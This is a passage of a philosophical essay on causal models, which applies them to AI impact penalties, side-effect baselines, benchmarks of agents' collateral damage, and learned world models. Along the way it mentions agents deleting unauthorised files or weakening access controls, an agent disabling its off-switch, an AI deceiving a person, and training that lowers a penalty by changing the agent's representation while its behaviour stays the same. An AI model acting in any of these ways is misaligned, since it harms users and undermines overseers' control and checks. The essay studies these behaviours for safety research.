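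Phil Dowe replaced marks with conserved quantities, such as energy, momentum and electric charge, whose total stays the same. In his theory, a causal process is the path through space and time of an object that has a conserved quantity, and a causal interaction occurs when two such paths meet and the objects exchange some of it. Suzy's rock gives momentum to the glass, while Billy's flies through empty air. Fire A heats the house, and fire B arrives too late to heat it. We reach both verdicts by finding out which objects interacted, without choosing variables. Process theories therefore help identify which particular event was the cause, unlike Cartwright's laws.

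However, physical connections are too common to pick out causes by themselves. Sunlight bounces off Billy onto the bottle, so energy passes from him to the bottle too. If we rule him out because this energy is far too small to break glass, we are asking what difference it made, not just whether a connection exists. Or suppose Suzy paints her rock blue before throwing it. An unbroken process runs from the painting to the shattering, but painting the rock blue didn't cause the bottle to break. An exchange of momentum also doesn't show which object is the cause, since the rock loses as much as the glass gains.

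Omissions raise the opposite problem, because nothing connects them to their outcomes. When the gardener fails to water the plants, nothing passes from him to them. Dowe answers that omissions stand in a counterfactual relation to outcomes, sometimes called quasi-causation, rather than genuinely causing them. Roughly, an omission quasi-causes an outcome if the omitted act would have prevented it through a genuine causal process. On this account, the Queen's failure to water the plants quasi-caused their death as much as the gardener's did.

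Jonathan Schaffer's examples of causation by disconnection make it difficult to defend process theories just by giving up causation by omission, because the examples include ordinary actions such as firing a gun. In many guns, a catch called the sear holds back a compressed spring. When someone pulls the trigger, the sear moves out of the way, the spring drives a striker into the cartridge, and the powder explodes. The striker gets its energy from the spring, and the bullet gets its energy from the powder. The trigger only removes an obstacle, so if causation required a transfer along the whole route, pulling the trigger wouldn't cause the victim's death.

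Throwing a rock depends on disconnection too. A nerve signal releases calcium in a muscle, which shifts a protein that had been blocking the muscle's filaments from gripping each other. The filaments then pull, using energy already stored in the muscle. If disconnection can't be causation, Suzy's decision to throw didn't cause her arm to move, and so didn't cause the bottle to break. Dowe could call this quasi-causation as well, but then quasi-causation would include most of what people do on purpose. Quasi-causation also depends on counterfactuals, so we would again have to decide which possibilities to consider.

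### Joining processes to models

Toby Handfield and colleagues (2008), in *The Metaphysics of Causal Models: Where's the Biff?*, try to combine causal models with an account of causal processes. They propose that each arrow in a model must correspond to a possible causal process, and that we must remove an arrow if events on another path make its process physically impossible.

In the three-variable model of the rocks, BS = ST ∨ BT. Suzy's rock destroys the bottle first, so no process that would break it can run from Billy's hand to the bottle. The proposal therefore removes the arrow from BT to BS, which leaves BS = ST. Suzy's throw then passes the but-for test and Billy's doesn't. Beckers's rule would let us remove either arrow, whereas Handfield and colleagues choose between them using a fact about the world, namely which rock arrived first. A realist can therefore get the ordinary verdict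 even from the model that seemed to treat the children alike.

Since the processes only need to be possible, the proposal can also handle omissions. Water could have flowed from the gardener's can to the plants, so a model may have an arrow between them. But water could also have flowed from the Queen's can, so a model may have an arrow there too. It is also physically possible for Billy to knock Suzy's rock aside, and if a model includes that option, there is a possible process by which he saves the bottle. The proposal gives a physical test for arrows and helps to identify the actual cause in cases of preemption, but it doesn't determine which possibilities to put in the model.

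### What makes an equation true

Two other theories concern what in the world makes a causal model's equations true. In *A Theory of Structural Determination*, Gallow begins with the common view that equations are correct if certain counterfactuals are true. He thinks the truth of these counterfactuals doesn't guarantee modularity, which lets us intervene on one variable while the other equations stay in force.

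Suppose a rifleman would fire if and only if his captain gave the order, and a deserter would die if and only if the rifleman fired. The captain doesn't give the order. These counterfactuals imply that the deserter would die if the captain gave the order, but not that the deserter's death would then still depend on whether the rifleman fired. So the equation for the death could become incorrect once we intervened on the captain. We could add another counterfactual to rule this out, but then we would need one for a second intervention after the first, and so on without end.

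Gallow instead requires an equation to hold throughout a set of possible worlds that he calls a causal field, borrowing J. L. Mackie's term. If we start from any world in the field and suppose that some of the other variables had different values, the worlds we reach must be in the field too. We can then intervene on the other variables as many times as we like without making the equation incorrect. He also requires that no model with the same variables meets this condition and contains more relations of dependence.

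An intervention on a variable takes us out of that variable's causal field but leaves us inside the fields of the others. Bribing the captain to give the order makes the rifleman fire, but it isn't an intervention on the rifleman, because he is still obeying the captain. If the captain doesn't want the deserter dead, putting a bullet-proof screen in front of the deserter might also lead the captain to give the order. The screen would be an intervention on the death, since the death would no longer depend on the shot.

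Gallow's theory needs a standard for which worlds to consider when we suppose that a variable had been different. Without one, we could choose a field in which the Earth's diameter is always a fixed multiple of Gallow's height, and conclude that his height determines the size of the Earth. He points out that the counterfactual view needs such a standard too, and he lets us use whichever one we already favour for counterfactuals.

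Even with a standard, the theory doesn't determine which variables to include. In another of Gallow's examples, a switch sends steam through either the left vent or the right one, and the steam heats a lid sitting on the right vent. While the lid stays there, a model can be correct if it makes the lid's heat depend on the switch alone. Gallow sees no reason why a model that adds a variable for the lid's position can't be correct too. The same seems to hold for the rocks, since the three-variable and five-variable models both pass his test. The theory establishes that both sets of equations are true but leaves open whether Billy's throw was a cause. Gallow's later theory, which aimed to make all correct models agree, needed further grounds for excluding models like the smaller one.

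### Why statistics can reveal causes

David Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, asks why researchers can learn about causes from correlations without doing experiments. Suppose weight and anxiety are uncorrelated in some population, but each is correlated with high blood pressure. If we haven't overlooked a common cause, such as social class, we can infer that weight and anxiety both affect blood pressure. If blood pressure affected them instead, we would expect them to be correlated with each other.

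Papineau represents the case with equations that include noise terms, which stand for all the small influences that we don't measure. Writing W for weight, A for anxiety, H for blood pressure and e for noise, we have:

- W = e_W
- A = e_A
- H = aW + bA + e_H

Russell's point about the symmetry of laws applies here. We can rearrange these equations so that weight and anxiety depend on blood pressure. If a and b are both 1, for example, we get W = H − (e_A + e_H) and A = H − (e_W + e_H). The rearranged equations are true of the same people, but both noise terms now contain e_H, so they are no longer independent of each other. Papineau uses this difference to say which way causation runs. On his account, one quantity causes another if and only if the first comes before the second in a chain of deterministic laws whose noise terms are probabilistically independent.

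This gives a realist an answer to Russell and Price that doesn't depend on anyone's perspective, since whether the noise terms are independent is a fact about the world. Papineau notes that physicists use similar assumptions to explain why heat flows in only one direction. He also rejects attempts to explain causation through action, because we have to know the causes before we can say which choices are rational. When parents choose an expensive school, for example, their wealth may affect both the choice and the child's exam results, so even the results of our own choices can mislead us about what we caused.

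Papineau, however, thinks that causation depends on large-scale patterns that disappear when we describe a system only in the terms of fundamental physics. If one hard particle hit another in an otherwise empty world, he says, it wouldn't cause the other to move, and a world in which it did is metaphysically impossible. So the case that seems most favourable to process theories isn't a case of causation on his theory. He also admits that people can construct artificial equations with independent noise that don't match real causes, and he proposes to exclude them, for instance because they aren't genuine laws or because they ignore the difference between large-scale and microscopic quantities. His theory therefore relies on some quantities being more natural than others, although he thinks the laws determine which ones are.

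Papineau says explicitly that general causal claims like "smoking causes lung cancer" don't settle what caused a particular patient's disease. To settle that, we need all the relevant factors and a causal model of the patient's case. His theory explains why the arrows in the model point the way they do. He identifies the actual cause by the familiar method of holding some variables fixed, and leaves the method's difficulties to others.

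Papineau also accepts that the choice of model can change the verdict, and he describes it as a matter of debate how far anything except pragmatic considerations constrains that choice. He is even less committed to a unique answer where the laws are chancy. Philosophers disagree about whether an event can cause an outcome that nothing determined, and he isn't sure there is a fact of the matter.

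## Whether an AI agent's impact can be defined without a representation

If physics doesn't determine the variables of a causal model, anyone who wants a causal verdict has to choose them. Designers of AI agents face this choice when they try to measure an agent's impact, meaning how much its actions change the world.

Many of these agents learn by reinforcement. A designer writes a reward function, which assigns numbers to states of the environment, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. If the function rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room but leaves out the vase in its path, the robot has no reason to avoid the vase. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues listed such side effects among the open problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), and they considered a general penalty for impact as one remedy. They thought side effects might vary less between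 tasks than goals do, so one penalty could work for many tasks.

Side effects are hard to prevent by listing them. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain that designers can usually foresee what matters for the task, but would also have to foresee everything else that could go wrong. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so penalizing any large change is a rough substitute for a full list.

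The problem also arises outside robotics. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) is about coding agents that complete a harmless task but delete unrelated files or weaken access controls while doing so. It calls this "harmful success" and warns that users who see a finished task may not notice the damage.

### Two ways to penalise impact

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward at every step. The agent receives

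- r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the task reward, s_{t+1} is the state that follows the agent's action, and s′_{t+1} is a baseline state. The function d measures how far s_{t+1} deviates from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. An agent with a large reward for making an omelette will still break eggs, but it won't break a vase to save a few steps.

Their measure of deviation is relative reachability. The reachability of a state y from a state x is

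- R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y if it follows the policy π, and γ is a discount factor. If γ is 1, this is the agent's best chance of ever getting to y. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all the states in a set S:

- d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in gridworlds, simulated rooms made of a few squares. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box sideways, or take a shorter route and push it into a corner, where it stays permanently. Relative reachability gives the second push a larger penalty, because it rules out every state in which the box isn't in a corner.

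Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace reachable states with goals. Besides the main reward function R, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R_1, R_2 and so on. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could expect to collect under R_i after taking action a in state s. Let ∅ be a no-op, an action in which the agent does nothing. Then:

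- PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|
- SCALE(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)
- R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Suppose the agent could collect 10 under one auxiliary reward and 6 under another if it did nothing now. If breaking a vase leaves the first at 10 but cuts the second to 2, the penalty is 4 and the scale is 16. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the agent's reward falls by 0.67 × 4/16, or about 0.17.

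The absolute value penalizes the agent for gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains because an agent that disables its off-switch keeps abilities it would have lost if shut down. If only losses counted, the agent would receive no penalty for this.

Someone has to make several choices before either formula yields a number.

| Choice | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
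|---|---|---|
| States | Which states to count, and with what weights | Which states the reward functions can tell apart |
| Baseline | The starting state, a world where the agent never acts, or one where it skips only its last action | The same options; Turner and colleagues take the last |
| No-op | What counts as the agent doing nothing | The same |
| Auxiliary rewards | In effect, one for reaching each state | Which goals, and how many |

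Krakovna and colleagues show that the choice of baseline changes how an agent behaves. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. A baseline in which the agent never acts removes this incentive, but an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt then puts it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Under the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, the agent leaves both the sushi and the rescued vase alone.

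But doing nothing isn't always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues note that if an agent is driving on a winding road, the no-op leads to a crash, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, where the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The stepwise penalty for opening the door is the same whether or not the agent then closes it, so the agent has no incentive to close it. They conclude that no existing baseline allows this kind of undoing while preventing the kind in which the agent puts the rescued vase back. They suggest using a causal graph to identify the consequences of completing the task, then preventing the agent from undoing those while letting it undo other effects. The designer would already need a causal model to do this.

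### A vase and a dusty floor

The choice of states is easier to overlook. Suppose a robot can either sweep a floor or break a vase, and we measure its impact by counting the variables that change value.

| Description | Sweeping the floor changes | Breaking the vase changes |
|---|---|---|
| One vase and eight dusty patches | 8 variables | 1 variable |
| One floor and ten pieces of vase | 1 variable | 10 variables |

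In the first description, each patch is dusty or clean and the vase is whole or broken. In the second, the whole floor is dusty or clean, and each piece of the vase is in its place or out of it. Both descriptions are accurate and agree about what the robot did, but sweeping ranks higher in the first and breaking the vase ranks higher in the second. Using the finest description doesn't obviously help, because a variable for every grain of dust would put sweeping ahead again. McDonald's conditions on apt models don't exclude either description, since the patches are distinct from one another and so are the pieces.

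Both penalties have a similar problem, because they depend on which states the designer distinguishes, though neither counts changed variables. Suppose the robot can't mend a broken vase and γ is 1. If the designer distinguishes only "whole" and "broken", breaking the vase makes one of the two states unreachable, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5. If the designer distinguishes ten places where the robot could stand the whole vase, breaking it makes ten of eleven states unreachable. If the designer instead distinguishes ten ways the robot could arrange the fragments, breaking it makes only one of eleven unreachable.

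The same thing happens with attainable utility if we choose the auxiliary rewards as Turner and colleagues did in their experiments, by giving every state a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose for simplicity that the agent can go to the best state within reach and stay there, so the most it can attain is the highest number among the reachable states. With n reachable states, this is n/(n + 1) on average. With one whole state and one broken state, breaking the vase lowers this average from 2/3 to 1/2, a loss of a quarter. The table gives both penalties before we multiply them by β or λ, with the second averaged over many random rewards.

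| States | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 whole, 1 broken | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 whole, 1 broken | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 1 whole, 10 broken | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, try to make any particular choice of variables unimportant by using a huge number of them. They observe that, physically, whatever an AI does or doesn't do will change the arrangement of particles from then on. What we want to prevent is important change. So they propose describing the world with millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If X is the event that someone turns the AI on, and V is a list of values for all the variables, one version of their penalty is

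- R = max_V |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

They hope that a powerful AI couldn't change the world much without disturbing some of these variables. They also say that designers must choose the variables carefully. The AI's own electricity consumption is unsuitable because it reveals whether the AI is on, but the whole county's consumption is suitable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

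The penalty also depends on how finely the variables divide the possibilities. Suppose a lottery draws one of a thousand tickets at random, and an AI, if turned on, rigs the draw so that the winner is always among the first 500. If the variable records only which half the winner comes from, the probability of the first half rises from 0.5 to 1, and R is 0.5. If it records the winning number, no number's probability changes by more than 0.001, and R is 0.001. Adding up the differences instead of taking the largest gives the same total with either variable, but it misses any change that the variables don't record.

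A well-chosen variable can also leave out what people care about. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The AI prefers a reaction that produces a little toxic waste to one that produces a lot of oxygen. They conclude that designers still have to specify the value of different effects.

### Impact on agents instead of on the world

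Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2019), argues in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that impact happens to agents, and that it is a mistake to look for it in the state of the world. An event has an impact on you if it changes your attainable utility, which is how well you can get what you want.

He supports this with cases in which the size of a change in the world doesn't match how much it matters to us. Jumbling stars that nobody can ever reach would change the state of the world enormously but wouldn't matter to us. Losing your keys or failing a crucial exam changes little in the world but may matter a lot. He also asks us to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus without knowing what anything is made of, and predicts that it would feel just as significant. If our sense of impact depended on how we divide the world into parts, learning some physics ought to change it.

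This is a good argument against measuring impact by counting variables. Suppose the owner of the vase wants to put flowers in it. Once the robot breaks it, she can't, whether we describe it as one vase or ten pieces. Sweeping the floor doesn't affect her flowers on either description. So if we fix a goal, we can redescribe the world without changing the measured impact, as long as the new description still represents whatever the goal is about. Turner accepts this condition. He says a description with only one state would be ridiculous, but that any description is acceptable if it can represent what we care about.

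The choice of representation has therefore become a choice of goals. If the owner dislikes the vase and is allergic to dust, sweeping has the greater impact on her. What she can attain also depends on what we hold fixed. If a restorer could mend the vase, she has lost only the price of a repair. Otherwise, she has lost the vase. McDonald's modal profiles settle what to hold fixed in such cases, and Turner's theory must settle this too.

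John Wentworth points out in a comment on Turner's post that our goals also depend on variables in our own picture of the world, which may not correspond to anything real. Someone who believes in ghosts may want them to be happy. An AI that preserves her ability to expect that they are happy may do so by deceiving her, and it's unclear what preserving her ability to make them happy would mean. Turner agrees that the formal definitions aren't yet good enough to serve as an AI's explicit objective.

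Another commenter, riceissa, objects that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values and concepts to work out its impact on people, and that an AI that had one might not need an impact measure. Matthew Barnett replies that the reward functions in a penalty can probably be slightly wrong without disaster, whereas a slightly wrong main goal might be catastrophic. This may be the best argument that the choice of goals matters less than the choice of states did, since on this view the goals only need to be close enough to the right ones.

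The experiments of Turner and colleagues give Barnett some support. In their gridworld tests, as few as five random reward functions were enough to prevent side effects, although random rewards carry no information about what the designer wanted. They infer that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. But the designers of a gridworld choose its states, which record little more than the positions of the agent and a few objects, so a random reward over those states rewards something like the position of a box. If the states also recorded the position of every air molecule, nearly all the differences between them would be in the air, and a random reward would mostly favour one arrangement of air over another. So even with random goals, the result depends on the choice of states, as it did with the vase.

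People sometimes revise a representation because it no longer serves their goals. In the same discussion, Kaj Sotala gives the example of American law, which used to hold that landowners controlled the air above their land "to an indefinite extent, upwards". When aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public. The Supreme Court upheld this in 1946, noting that the operator of every transcontinental flight would otherwise face countless trespass suits. A flight over a farm had counted as an intrusion on the farmer's property only under a concept of ownership that people then changed.

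### A file that would have gone anyway

Designers may also want to know which changes are the agent's doing. Causation alone is too broad for this. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. The breakfast made the difference, but they don't want to call the impact high, because many minor things could have swung an election that close. They prefer to ask which changes someone could have predicted.

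The difficulty remains even when everyone knows what will happen. For example, an agent deletes a file at noon that a scheduled job would otherwise have deleted at 11 p.m. The agent's act affects whether the file exists at 3 p.m., but not whether it exists at midnight.

Let A be 1 if the agent deletes the file, J be 1 if the job deletes it, S be 1 if someone has scheduled the job, and G be 1 if the file is gone at midnight. The job can delete the file only if the file still exists. The table applies Halpern's 2015 definition to three models in which A and G are both 1.

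| Variables | Equations | Is the agent's act a cause of G = 1? |
|---|---|---|
| A, G | G = 1 | No |
| A, J, G | J = ¬A, G = A ∨ J | Yes, if we hold J at 0 |
| A, S, G | G = A ∨ S | Only as part of a cause, together with the schedule |

The second model has the same form as the story in which Billy waits. The second and third models both include the job, but the second has a variable for whether the job deleted the file, and the third has one for whether someone scheduled the job.

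Gallow would reject the first model, because its equation can never yield 0. In the second, his 2021 theory makes the agent's act a cause if both the deletion and the file's absence are deviant. This seems right if files stay put unless something removes them. But suppose the file was in a temporary folder that the system empties every night. The default might then be for the file to be gone by midnight, and on Gallow's theory default states have no causes. His later theory also depends on whether the job's deleting nothing is a default. If it is, we can leave J out of the model, and the agent's act is a cause. If it is deviant, because the job was due to delete the file, we have to include J. Changing A and J together leaves the file gone, so the act isn't a cause.

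McDonald would also reject the first model, because the job's deletion is a partial mediator between the agent's act and the file's absence. On her view, the answer depends on the modal profile. If the job could have failed, perhaps because the server crashed, it is possible that nothing deletes the file, and relative to that profile the agent's act is a cause. If we hold fixed that the job runs and works, either the agent or the job deletes the file, and the act isn't a cause, as with the two lamps when one of them has to be on. Engineers can find out how often the job fails, but they can't tell from the logs whether a one-in-a-million failure belongs in the profile.

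Impact penalties can penalize the agent for part of the deletion. The stepwise version that Krakovna and colleagues propose compares the future after the agent's action with the future after a no-op, moment by moment, and gives later moments less weight. It penalizes the agent for the eleven hours in which the file is missing only because of its act. If each step lasts an hour and the discount factor is 0.99, the penalty is 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about a tenth, of what it would have been with no job scheduled. If each step lasts a minute and the factor stays the same, it is over 99%. The choice of baseline can matter even more. If the agent itself scheduled the job the previous day, then in the world where the agent never acts, there is no job and the file survives.

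Formal definitions of harm take similar things as given. Beckers, Halpern and the computer scientist Hana Chockler build a definition on Halpern's account of causation, adding a utility function for the person affected and a default utility. An outcome can be a harm only if its utility is below the default. Jonathan Richens and colleagues compare the actual outcome with the one that would have followed a default action. Both definitions start from a causal model that someone has already supplied.

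If the model includes J, the first definition counts the deletion as a harm to the file's owner if her default is having the file at midnight, but not if her default is the empty folder that the schedule would have left her. On the basic version of the second definition, with doing nothing as the default action, the deletion does her no harm as far as midnight is concerned, because the file would have been gone anyway.

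### From penalties to permissions

Researchers have extended the penalties since 2019, but the penalties still depend on their designers' choices. Lindner and colleagues report that Turner and others scaled attainable utility preservation to more complex environments, but that baselines, deviation measures and the weight of the penalty still posed problems. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes existing impact measures as limited to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, because they need observable states, whereas advanced agents work in open-ended environments where much is hidden. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) acknowledges that an effect is good or bad only by comparison with some reference, and uses the stepwise baseline for its altruistic agent. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), work on side effects still often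 uses a baseline in which the agent takes no action.

Another approach is to grade the agent instead of its actions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) scores agents' causal impact from 0 to 1, with cut-offs at 0.33 and 0.67, and draws on empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. This score also depends on representation. Turner and colleagues had already declined to use empowerment as a penalty because it is too sensitive to how designers encode the agent's actions.

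Researchers have mostly studied the side effects of agents built on language models by testing finished systems, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes. One such test, in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), contains 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers list the changes, or "writes", that the user has authorised, including minor bookkeeping. Any other write the agent makes is collateral damage. For example, an agent asked to cancel one meeting in a recurring series does collateral damage if it cancels the whole series.

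The researchers ran eleven models on every task, for a total of 2,211 runs. They found collateral damage in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of those that achieved the user's goal. Much of it came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when she had sent two with that subject. The researchers had told the models to ask in such cases, and counted any write made before asking as a violation. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the successful runs included an unauthorised write. Across all tasks, the rate of collateral damage ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, though the two achieved the user's goal at fairly similar rates.

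This measure avoids the problem of the vase and the dust, because a run counts as damaging if it contains any unauthorised write, however many there are. It also gives a definite answer about the deleted file. If nobody authorised the agent to delete it, the deletion was collateral damage, whatever the scheduled job would have done that night. But the researchers say that the measure captures non-compliance and not the severity of the consequences, and they call their boundary "an explicit, auditable default rather than a universally correct boundary".

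*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns insuring the actions of AI agents, writes the choices into a contract. The contract lists the parts of the world that count, such as financial ledgers, databases and messages to third parties, and can also identify the no-op. An action has side effects if it changes one of those parts, compared with the no-op, and the agent can't freely undo the change within time and cost limits set by the contract. Deleting the file at noon would therefore have a side effect under a contract that covers the file's folder, if the agent couldn't restore the file in time, but not under a contract that leaves the folder out.

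## Who would fix the representation for an AI agent

Whoever writes a contract like this decides what counts as an effect. For an AI agent, that could be its designer, the agent through the model it learns, the people its actions affect, or the courts, regulators or investigators who look into a failure afterwards. Each would gain from some choices more than others.

### The case for and against each candidate

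At present, designers choose the representation. They know what the system is for and what its sensors can detect, and they can test a representation before release. An agent that learns from an impact penalty also needs the penalty during training, when designers are usually the only people involved. But a company that has to report its robots' side effects has an incentive to count a broken vase as one change rather than ten. It might also choose the coarser description for an innocent reason, such as cheaper sensors, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason it had.

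The agent could instead learn a representation from data. It might pick up things its designers never thought of, and it could keep adjusting as its surroundings change. But if the penalty depends on a representation that the agent is still learning, training can lower the penalty by changing the representation instead of the agent's behaviour. For example, if the representation records only what is in a folder at midnight, the agent would not be penalised for deleting a file at noon that a scheduled job would have removed that night. Designers could avoid this by training the representation separately, on prediction alone.

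The people affected know best what matters to them. If impact means a change in how well someone can get what they want, as Turner argues, then the owner of the vase is the authority on whether she wanted it for flowers. But an agent may affect thousands of people who want different things, and many of them won't know beforehand that it will affect them. They also have something to gain from how the damage is represented. An owner whose compensation depends on how much the robot damaged has a reason to list ten pieces rather than one vase.

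Courts, regulators and investigators can hear from everyone and usually have no stake in the answer, so they are well placed to judge the kind of argument over models that Halpern and Pearl recommend. However, they get involved too late to train the agent, and they depend on whatever records the designer kept. They are also not always neutral, since a regulator that approved a system has a reason not to count its approval among the causes of an accident.

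### Whether capable agents would agree anyway

Perhaps nobody needs to choose the representation, because any sufficiently capable agent will end up with the same model of the world. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a result of this kind for an agent that makes one decision in an environment whose variables can be intervened on. If the agent knows what each intervention has changed and still chooses optimally after every one, its choices are enough to infer the causal structure and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its reward.

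A small example shows how choices can reveal this much. Suppose an agent decides whether to take an umbrella. Compared with leaving it at home, taking it is worth 4 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't. Let p be the probability of rain if someone forces the air pressure down. We tell the agent that someone will do this with probability r, and will otherwise make sure that the day stays dry. Taking the umbrella is then worth

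- r(5p − 1) − (1 − r) = 5pr − 1

so the agent should take it only if r is above 1/(5p). If it starts to take the umbrella at r = 0.25, then p is 0.8. We can do the same with a barometer's needle. The agent will switch at the same point whether we force the needle up or down, which shows that the needle doesn't affect the rain.

The theorem also holds approximately. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than the best ones, we can recover a model whose errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, though we may miss weak causal connections. Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can work out good choices after any of these changes.

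Richens and Everitt assume that we know the agent's reward function and that its decision doesn't affect the environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions that do affect it. The theorem can also fail for environments with specially chosen probabilities. For the choice of representation, however, the most important assumption is that the variables are already chosen. The set includes every common cause of its members, and the agent has to cope with interventions on all of them. Richens and Everitt give a change in the set of variables as an example of a shift that interventions don't naturally represent.

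Suppose we add a little chance to the story of the rocks, to avoid the exceptions. An agent that copes with every change to the two throws and the bottle must have learned the three-variable model. If it also copes with changes to whether each rock hits, it must have learned the five-variable model. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either set of variables. The agent also only has to learn what would happen under each intervention. As Beckers's example of the two treatments showed, this may not determine what would have happened to a particular patient, and verdicts about actual causes depend on that.

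Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace changes in the environment with changes in the goal. Their agent observes every state of an environment that has finitely many states, and it can pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals. Let δ be the most by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible, as a proportion. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, we can recover an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices with an error of at most

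- |P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to make the agent choose between incompatible goals, since its choice shows which one is more likely to succeed. If P is 0.5, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error fell as agents learned to handle longer sequences, even though they failed completely at some goals. An agent that only has to get the next step right needn't have learned a model.

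Here too, the states are specified first. An agent that can reach long sequences of goals stated in terms of a "whole" or "broken" vase must have learned how those two states change. If it can also reach goals about the positions of ten fragments, it must have learned that description as well. Greater generality therefore adds representations without selecting one. Richens and colleagues add that the direction of causation between two variables that change in the same step can't generally be inferred from the transition probabilities, so an agent can reach its goals very well without knowing it.

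Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, come closer to showing that the variables themselves would converge. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different latent variables, which are variables that a model includes although nobody observes them directly. They ask when one agent's variable is bound to be a function of the other's. For two observations X₁ and X₂, the variable has to meet two conditions:

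- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the variable.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the variable, and so does X₂ alone.

Temperature is the standard example. If two separate portions of a gas are in equilibrium, we can work out the temperature from either portion, and once we know it, we learn nothing more about one portion from the details of the other. Another agent might track molecules instead, but its variables will still determine the temperature.

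Redundancy is necessary because the other agent could use either X₁ or X₂ as its latent variable. For our variable to be a function of the other agent's in both cases, X₁ and X₂ must each be enough to determine it. If the conditions hold only approximately, so do the theorems.

There is some evidence that different agents' concepts converge. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, and that researchers can graft parts of one neural network onto another. But their theorem assumes that the agents already agree on how to divide up the observations, and a variable that meets both conditions doesn't always exist. Whether a bottle is broken might come close to meeting them, since almost any shard shows it. But which rock reached it first might show only on the lawyer's film, and a variable that only one observation reveals isn't redundant. So agents may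 not be guaranteed to converge on the variables that decide whether Billy's throw was a cause.

### Reading variables out of a neural network

To use an agent's own representation, we would also have to find it inside a neural network. Researchers often do this by causal abstraction, in which they propose an algorithm with a few variables and search for a map from the network's internal state to those variables. To test the map, they run the network on one input, replace the part of its state that is supposed to encode a variable with the corresponding part from a run on a different input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

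Most of this work allows only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, causal abstraction becomes trivial. Any network then matches any algorithm for the task, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- every layer of the network preserves all the information in the input;
- every layer can be set to a state that yields any given output;
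- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Their experiments suggest that the last condition isn't needed in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone. The model must then name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible enough map, the test gave near-perfect scores even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect only once the model had finished training.

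The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't show that anyone could find it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In another task, one of the proposed algorithms scored only about 50% with every map, probably because the maps weren't powerful enough. Still, if somebody reports that an agent's network has a variable for the whole vase, we need to know which maps they allowed.

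Evidence about how networks store information could justify the limit. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear representations. Sutter and colleagues, however, think the evidence strongly suggests that some concepts are non-linear. Until researchers settle this, leaving the choice of representation to the agent still requires a person to choose the map.

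### How tort law chooses the comparison

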